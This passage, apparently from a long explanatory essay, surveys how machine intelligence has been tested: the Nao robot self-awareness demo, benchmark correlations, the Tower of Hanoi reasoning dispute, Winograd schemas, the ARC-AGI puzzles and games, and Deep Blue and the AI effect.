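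Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, report how they ran this in 2015 with three Nao robots, small humanoid machines, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State:

1. The researchers gave the robots the rules of the puzzle in a formal logic and connected them to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs.
2. They tapped each robot on the head in place of a pill, having secretly muted two of them.
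3. They asked, "Which pill did you receive?"
4. The prover found no proof for any robot, so all three tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound.
5. That robot detected its own voice and added the fact to its store of knowledge. The prover tried again and succeeded, and the robot announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

The proof is short. A robot that has taken a dumbing pill cannot speak, and this robot has just spoken, so it did not take one. The researchers supplied the first premise and chose a form of the rule of inference that made this proof easier. Selmer Bringsjord, who led the group, had published a formal solution in 2010. In an earlier computer simulation, the researchers gave the robot a formula that recorded what it had said, rather than modeling its hearing.

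Popular reports claimed much more than the experiment showed. According to Engadget's *Cute Nao robot exhibits a moment of self-awareness* (2015), the robot "was self-aware at that particular point in time". The Independent's *A robot has passed a self-awareness test* included caveats below the headline, but also said that a "super-computer", meaning Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test the year before.

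Researchers at Utrecht University called such reports a "gross exaggeration" in REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015). They pointed out that the robot needed only some familiar logical steps and a memory of what it had said. Self-consciousness probably requires some ability to observe oneself, but that ability isn't sufficient, and remembering one's last remark hardly seems to be the kind required.

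Bringsjord says in his paper's disclaimer that he does not believe the robots are self-conscious, because he thinks no mere machine can be. He wanted a definite test to build towards, and the demonstration was real engineering that connected a spoken question to a proof and the proof to a spoken answer. If someone starts with a probability of zero that a robot is self-conscious, no test result can raise it. Anyone who starts with a higher probability should still raise it only slightly, because a robot with no self-awareness would almost always pass once its makers had given it those premises.

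### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers in general were reading too much into their early results. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, wrote that machines could already think, learn and create, and would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". With Cliff Shaw, they had written the General Problem Solver, a program that found a difference between the current situation and the goal, then looked for an action to reduce it. But its programmers had to supply a table of which actions reduced which differences for each new kind of problem.

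"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, described a pattern in several branches of AI. Researchers quickly succeeded at a simple task, predicted much more success, and then got stuck. Dreyfus remarked that, by their idea of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be getting closer to the moon. In a 2012 article, "A History of First Step Fallacies", he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake, which is to assume that a successful first step puts the last one within reach, although a serious obstacle may lie in between.

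Dreyfus was right about the inference because, in terms of the odds calculation, the researchers treated a prepared puzzle as if it were an unforeseen one. In 2012 he made the stronger claim that there was no reason to think the field was making any progress towards machine intelligence. The best evidence against this claim is the systems that did generalise.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces how game programs moved from using knowledge that people wrote in for one game to using methods that learn. In 2013 a program learned to play Atari video games just from the pixels on the screen. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, later learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, but it had to train separately for each game, and each trained player could play only one.

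One trained language model can do many tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts this with AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

The success of language models counts against Dreyfus's pessimism, but it doesn't justify the researchers he criticised. Language models did not grow out of the General Problem Solver, and nobody could have foreseen them from its success on a few puzzles. People's belief that language models generalise also rests on seeing them do many different tasks, which is better evidence than any single achievement.

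### Do models' scores go together?

Scores on different benchmarks correlate across AI models, as test scores do across people, so a model's score on one benchmark should predict its scores on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order. Benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, correlate at 0.79, while benchmarks of different kinds correlate at 0.68.

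In Epoch AI's larger set of 39 benchmarks, the first principal component accounts for about half the variation, about the same share as in people. Newer studies find a bigger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component accounts for 79% of the variation among 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks, using a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Zhu also predicted scores on each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work from a model's average on the other eleven, which explained 77% of the differences between models.

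A correlation like this can arise without any general ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Newer models likewise tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so any set of models that spans several years will show high correlations. Zhu found that the general factor tracks release date closely. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks from 75% to 60%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

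Krakauer grouped models by release date to study the same problem. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The drop might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the groups were small, with eight models in the earlier one and four in the later. There is no sign in Zhu's larger and more recent sample that the general factor has disappeared, although that sample mixes models of different ages.

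Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers pay for work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

A small piece of evidence suggests that AI models do well on many benchmarks because developers work on each skill, rather than because one general ability improves them all. After the general factor, the next component in Epoch AI's data is highest for models that are good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and this did not make its models exceptional at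 mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark on something unusual that developers had not prepared for, but outsiders can't be sure what qualifies because they don't know what the models saw in training.

The answer affects how to interpret a single score. In the contingent world, a high score predicts other scores on the kinds of tasks that developers have worked on, but is much less informative about other tasks. Even in the deep world, the human pattern may not hold for models. A person who can solve olympiad problems can nearly always do easy tasks too, but *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty doesn't fit both.

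### Failing at the Tower of Hanoi

People also take a failure as evidence that a system lacks the ability. In the example with the unforeseen puzzle, 40 of the 200 general systems and 760 of the 800 narrow ones fail, so a failure lowers the estimated chance that a system is general from 20% to 5%. This reasoning works only if a system with the ability would seldom fail. If general systems failed a task 90% of the time and narrow ones always did, a failure would lower the estimate only to about 18%.

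In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a widely reported argument of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, you move the top nine out of the way, move the largest, and move the nine back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

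With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Beyond that its accuracy fell to almost zero, and other models failed in the same way. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't improve accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

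Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, discussed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. He admitted that his argument is weakened by the fact that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that we invented computers to do such tedious things for us.

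*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by the model Claude Opus, makes three objections. The most damaging concerns another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had scored models as failing it. Lawsen also suggested that models stop short because the list of moves is too long. But by his own estimate of ten tokens (word pieces) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the models' accuracy collapsed well before that, so he was left arguing that the models chose to stop early.

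For his third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they had the method, which may explain why Apple's hint made no difference. But it is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program appears in many textbooks and the models had probably seen it before.

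Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable River Crossing problems, the model solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the problem, but the model still struggled at around eight disks.

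The simplest explanation for much of this is that models make occasional slips. If each move is right with the same probability, the chance of a perfect solution is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solution if 99% of moves are right | Perfect solution if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
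| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model that makes one error in every hundred moves would appear to master the puzzle at five disks and lose the ability to reason at ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this account. Models had to make a growing number of moves on a ten-disk puzzle, with the labels shuffled so that they couldn't recite a solution. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's experiment, following the curve that small random errors would produce.

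Slips don't explain all the failures. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come equally far into the solution, on average, however many disks there are. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the puzzle together, the pair often made no illegal moves but got stuck going back and forth, which looks more like a failure to plan. Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, a solvable case that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had less to learn from because the web has fewer examples of that puzzle.

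Later models have not ended the dispute. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt collapses, often of more than 50 percentage points. They had expected performance to decline gradually if the models were reasoning and to collapse if they were only matching patterns. But the same paper gives the formula behind the table above and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse, so at least for the Tower of Hanoi, their test can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. On stacking blocks, another of Apple's puzzles, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed.

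If slips are the main problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Its designers split the task into single moves and had copies of a language model vote on each one. The collapse disappeared without the language model having to reason any better, though a critic could credit the designers, who decided how to divide the work.

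## Have the proposed replacements for the Turing test done better?

The Turing test rewards machines that deceive people, as Hayes and Ford complained, and puzzles reward machines that somebody has prepared for them. A better test would measure ability without rewarding deception or preparation, and would be hard to pass by a shortcut. Some proposals, such as the Lovelace test, concern creativity. Two others have a long record of results and use short questions, one about pronouns and the other about coloured grids.

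### Winograd schemas

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, used this sentence in his 1972 thesis:

> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences like these, which he called Winograd schemas.

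*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the schemas seemed to need common sense. The two sentences in a schema differ by one word and have the same grammar, so the reader must use knowledge of the world, such as that a council worried about violence might refuse a permit. In another schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other. To work out what "it" refers to in both, a reader has to know how size affects whether one thing fits inside another.

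Levesque ruled out sentence pairs whose answers the words alone give away. If women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, "they" can't refer to the pills. He also ruled out words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would be right for only one sentence in each pair, so it would average 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%. The machine doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, and marking the answers takes no judgement.

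Some researchers doubted the Winograd schema challenge from the start. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding. Hofstadter had been wrong about chess in 1979, but he was right about this. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge. Craig Boutilier asked the schemas' designers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

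In the only competition, held in 2016, six systems tried 60 pronoun problems meant as a qualifying round. The best scored 58%, which could have been luck with so few questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the schemas themselves, 57.1%, to 2018. A language model by Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, as Hovy had foreseen, reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's model reached 90.1% that November. Both models had learned from huge amounts of text, and their developers had then trained them further on similar pronoun problems. One method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn and see which version of the sentence the model rates as more probable.

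Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed and that solving the schemas does not show common sense, let alone intelligence. Some answers can be guessed from word association. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People usually repair roofs and remove trees, so the verb suggests the answer. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. A third group attributed the models' high scores to lax scoring, leftover clues and knowledge leaked from training text, and the scores dropped significantly once the group corrected for these.

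The other conclusion is that the machines had gained the ability the test measured. Word association can't explain a score of 90%, because a program that got all 37 easy sentences right and guessed at the other 236 would average about 57%. That matches the 2018 result but not the 2019 results. The models had become good at working out what pronouns refer to, including in many sentences that were hard to solve by association.

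Resolving the pronouns in the schemas is weak evidence of general common sense if a model has practised on similar sentences. The designers believed that a system with the knowledge to solve the schemas would know much more besides, which is a reasonable assumption about a person but not about such a model. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues could cite plenty of nonsense from language models as evidence that they still lacked common sense. Those examples are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but a high score on the schemas can't show whether the newer models have common sense either.

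### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He tried to make such preparation count against a system by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, puts the question as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

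In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks of this quantity:

**skill reached × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)**

Prior knowledge is what a system has before it starts on the task, including anything its makers built into it. Experience is the practice or examples it then gets. The difficulty of generalisation is how much the test situations differ from the practice situations.

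Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a board game, so the numerator is 1 for both, and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 990, they score 1/(10 + 10) = 1/20 and 1/(10 + 990) = 1/1,000. By this measure, the first is 50 times as intelligent at learning the game.

Chollet's full definition expresses these quantities through the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. No general method exists for finding that length, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be used to score them. It also doesn't specify which tasks to average over or how to count the prior knowledge people have from evolution. Chollet responded by using puzzles that require only the knowledge he thought everyone starts with, such as the idea of an object and some basic geometry.

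### A grid puzzle

These puzzles make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, where # is a blue cell, o is yellow and a dot is empty:

```
Example 1                    Example 2

. . . . .     . . . . .      # # # # .     # # # # .
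. # # # .     . # # # .      # . . # .     # o o # .
. # . # .  →  . # o # .      # # # # .  →  # # # # .
. # # # .     . # # # .      . . . . .     . . . . .
. . . . .     . . . . .      . # # # .     . # # # .
                             . # . # .     . # . # .
                             . . . . .     . . . . .

New grid

. # # # # .
. # . . # .
. # . # # .
. # # # . .
. . . . . .
# # # . . .
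# . . . . .
# # # . . .
```

After the first example, the rule could be to put yellow in the middle of the grid, or in any gap between two blue cells in a row. The second example rules out both, because its yellow cells are not in the middle and the arch at the bottom has a gap between two blue cells that stays empty. The remaining explanation is that yellow fills any space that blue completely surrounds. In the new grid, the three empty cells inside the closed upper shape turn yellow, and the lower shape doesn't change because it is open on the right.

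Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't memorise the answers, and two or three examples are too few for ordinary training. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search. The program tried combinations of simple, human-written grid operations until one turned every "before" into its "after". With 100 operations there are a million chains of three, which a computer can check quickly, but each further step makes the search a hundred times larger.

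### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Progress over the next four years was slow, though language models improved enormously at other things. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that answer without working through a problem still do poorly on the original puzzles. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains on the examples in each puzzle before answering. Late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, made the breakthrough.

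ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but each puzzle required combining several rules. A typical puzzle took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the previous version. When ARC Prize (2025) announced it, non-reasoning language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives that year's winning competition score as 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. By December, a startup called Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described this result as far beyond human level.

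When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. On 4 December 2026, the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). A model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

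The foundation thinks that preparation explains part of the progress on the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The private puzzles are then largely familiar to the model, even though nobody has leaked them. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation saw the model refer to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.

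In March 2026 the foundation replaced the still grids with small video games. An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two people finished.

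The score depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with a person who did well on the same level. The foundation divides the person's count by the machine's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the machine gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a machine that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score under 7%.

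Such rules make very low scores easy to misread, and at release no leading model scored above 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the low score by pointing to the official set-up, which, as The Decoder puts it, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarise older parts of the game instead of cutting them off, the score tripled.

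ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to compare companies fairly. It later began to report both kinds of result. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, but 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

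ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should manage with notes alone. But the people who set the human baseline remembered why they had made their last move, so the higher figures are fairer for comparing models with people, while the lower ones are better for comparing models with each other.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
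| Format | Still grids | Still grids, harder rules | Games without instructions |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Early machine scores | 20% (2020) | 0% to single digits | 0.5% or less |
| Best competition score | 53.5% (2024) | 91.25% (2026) | 72.56% (2026) |
| Best score for a company's model, with cost | – | – | 100%; an earlier 99.9% cost about $340 a game |

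Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Winograd paper, wrote on the day of the Astra result that success on ARC-AGI was "great and impressive" but not proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said the main unknown was how robust the model's ability is, and he regretted that outsiders knew so little about how the system works. This lack of information also makes it hard to rule out that Astra had practised on similar games, but its notes suggest that it was working out the rules as it played. It recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the planned order of moves in its own compact shorthand.

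### Should a test count the cost?

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much as a person based on the payment per attempt, or about half a million times as much based on the brain's energy alone.

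*Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) proposes adding energy use to Turing's test. The interrogator still questions two hidden players but also sees how much energy each uses for every answer. An imaginary device, the "psychoergometer", measures this energy in the same units for people and machines. A calculator, a person and a language model can all solve Turing's addition problem, for example, but each uses a different amount of energy. Winchell asks why anyone would use a language model for arithmetic when a calculator does it better with less energy.

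Winchell admits that the energy meter is impossible in practice, and suggests that one measuring only part of the energy might be enough. A deeper difficulty is that an energy meter brings back one of the physical differences that Turing's typed answers were meant to hide. Winchell expects machines to become at least as efficient as people on most tasks. A machine that became more efficient on better chips would be harder to tell from a person, but it would not think any better. Winchell's test mainly shows which tool to use for a job.

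Counting some resources still makes sense, because with no limit even Block's look-up machine could hold a conversation. Resource use can also be evidence about a program's method. If the resources it needs multiply with each extra step in a puzzle, it will probably fail on longer puzzles.

Total cost is a poor measure of intelligence. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle attempted. It gets about 3,800 correct answers per dollar, compared with roughly one for the 2025 competition winner, but nobody would conclude that it is thousands of times as intelligent. Total cost can also fall when a model reasons more. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 at its low reasoning setting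 and 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest.

Chollet's definition avoids much of this trouble because it counts knowledge and experience, not money or energy. A person who learns a game in ten moves has learned it more efficiently than one who needs a thousand. The ARC-AGI-3 scoring comes close to this definition by counting actions, but it leaves out any practice a model had before the game began, which Chollet's formula would count.

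A fixed budget is a more practical way to account for cost, since it limits brute force without treating the cheapest system as the most intelligent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a competition limit of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Frieder's (2026) *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* reports a score of 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a compressed open model, one graphics processor and nine hours of computing. The system tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions and recorded which ones it had confirmed or ruled out.

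### Tests that wear out

The Winograd schemas lasted about eight years and the first ARC puzzles about five. ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two, and Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its release.

Designers learned from each round of tests. The schemas showed that a right answer does not always mean sound reasoning. Charles Ortiz had suggested in 2013 that systems should also explain their choices, and models that later picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. The first ARC puzzles showed that making language models larger was not enough until the models also reasoned before answering. After ARC-AGI-2, the foundation decided that secret questions must differ in kind from the public ones. It therefore published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games, all fairly easy, and held back 110 with mostly different mechanics. It also expected machines to need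 many more actions than people even when they won, but Astra proved that wrong.

Mitropolsky and colleagues' imitation test may stay useful for longer, because a better judge makes it harder. But the agents still win by deception, which the replacements were supposed to avoid.

The ARC puzzles have done better than the Turing test at showing what machines lacked at a given time. A machine could not pass them by posing as a shy teenager, and the jump in scores in late 2024 reflected a real change in what models could do. Low scores still have to be interpreted with care, as the effect of OpenAI's two settings shows. High scores have never proved much, and the foundation said before Astra's success that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence. Its stated aim is to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, so it has to replace each test that machines pass.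 It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will concern the invention of new ideas, in early 2027.

The alternative is to give machines real work to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

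## Why do achievements stop counting as intelligence once machines manage them?

ARC Prize replaces its tests as machines pass them. When a machine succeeds at a task, many people instead conclude that the task never needed intelligence, a reaction known as the AI effect. Chess is the best case for studying this effect because people had treated the game as a test of thought for decades, and the champion who lost to Deep Blue wrote about what he felt while playing it.

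### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took forty years instead. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story of February 1996, Simon admitted that he had not expected computers to catch up with people through brute force.

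A chess program uses an evaluation function to score the positions where it stops looking ahead. The simplest one adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1 and a knight as 3. The program then works backwards, assuming its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A could lead to a score of +3 or −2, depending on the reply, and move B to +1 or 0. The program values A at −2 and B at 0, so it plays B.

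Deep Blue did this on an enormous scale. A Washington Examiner essay says it examined 200 million positions a second, which is 36 billion in three minutes. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit a custom chess chip and a system that ran many such chips in parallel. The machine also searched further along the most critical lines of play and used a database of grandmasters' games. Its evaluation function scored about 8,000 features of a position, such as how exposed the king was.

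### Kasparov's two verdicts

In 1996, Garry Kasparov lost the opening game of the first of his two matches against the computer Deep Blue. During the game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Kasparov often made such sacrifices himself, damaging an opponent's position to gain an advantage much later, but he thought no computer would. In TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he could feel and even smell a new kind of intelligence across the table.

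Kasparov later found out that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so for the machine it was no sacrifice. This "reassured" him. He changed the order of a well-known opening so that the computer could not match the position to its database, and he went on to win the match. He also wondered whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for completely different reasons from his own, but said he had not had time to answer.

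In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue turned down a decisive short-term advantage. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov called this "a very human sense of danger" and thought it might deserve a Nobel Prize. He then resigned a game he might have saved, because he wrongly trusted the computer not to have missed his escape. He asked IBM to reveal how it had played so well and challenged it to ten more games, but The Spokesman-Review's *Kasparov Wants Rematch With IBM* reports that the designers would not commit themselves.

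Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue fell in 1996 when he learned how it had chosen its move, and stayed high in 1997 when he had no such explanation. This fits Turing's 1948 remark about observers. But Kasparov wrote the less favorable verdict after winning and the more favorable one after losing, and a beaten champion has an obvious reason to think well of his opponent. According to *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), by August 2026 he was saying that chess had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and that things toddlers do effortlessly, such as walking and picking up objects, had been extraordinarily hard.

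### Three claims that cannot all be true

By 1997 it was difficult to go on believing all of these:

1. Playing chess at the highest level takes thought.
2. Deep Blue plays chess at the highest level.
3. Deep Blue does not think.

Simon gave up the claim that Deep Blue does not think. He held that thinking consists of recognising things and searching selectively. Like a human player, Deep Blue discarded useless moves without following them up, although it relied much more on calculation.

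Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about whether chess requires thought, even though Kasparov had just won the 1996 match against the computer. "I used to think chess required thought," he told The New York Times. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play well without deep thinking, which he compared to flying without flapping wings. He added that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul, and that he would find it terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

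Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made the same argument in TIME during the 1997 match. He wrote that a person must use their mind to do arithmetic, but we learned from calculators that a machine can do it without one, and we should now conclude the same about chess.

People who denied that Deep Blue was thinking had good reasons beyond a feeling that machines can't think. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, though a person who played as well could answer both at once. He also argued that the 1996 match had proved Hofstadter right at a deeper level, because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. A year later, Kasparov's strategy against computers worked only in the opening game, and he lost the match.

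Some critics did not change their standards. John Searle dismissed Deep Blue as "a hunk of junk" and said that human intelligence requires consciousness, much as he had argued since 1980. Gelernter wrote that whatever feats computers perform, inside they will remain an "absolute zero". Both can be criticized for holding views that no performance could have changed, so they could not treat the chess result as evidence about whether machines can think.

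The press was anxious as well as dismissive. The New York Times wrote in 1996 that the sanctity of human intelligence "seemed to dodge a bullet", while a TIME essay called the single game Kasparov lost "species-defining". The column Science Musings (1996) described relief in most of the commentary and, behind it, an unspoken fear that our minds are more like Deep Blue than we care to admit.

People soon proposed new tests. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested playing Go or filling out a tax form without triggering an audit. A machine beat a top Go player twenty years later. In *Blues for Deep Blue*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, Selmer Bringsjord proposed testing whether a machine could create, for instance by writing fiction.

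### Tesler, McCorduck and Brooks

In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", according to his *CV*. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they don't count anything a machine or an animal can do as intelligence. People usually misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is "whatever hasn't been done yet", which is about which programs people call AI. Hofstadter printed this version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, seventeen years before he changed his own mind about chess.

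In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the problems they have not yet solved. This paradox concerns who gets the credit rather than what counts as intelligence. Someone who thinks of speech recognition as an ordinary phone feature may have no opinion about whether it takes intelligence.

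In a short essay for the website Edge, McCorduck suggested a motive. She wrote that the dispute depends on a "social, not scientific" definition of thinking, and that it mattered most to a generation of Western intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence.

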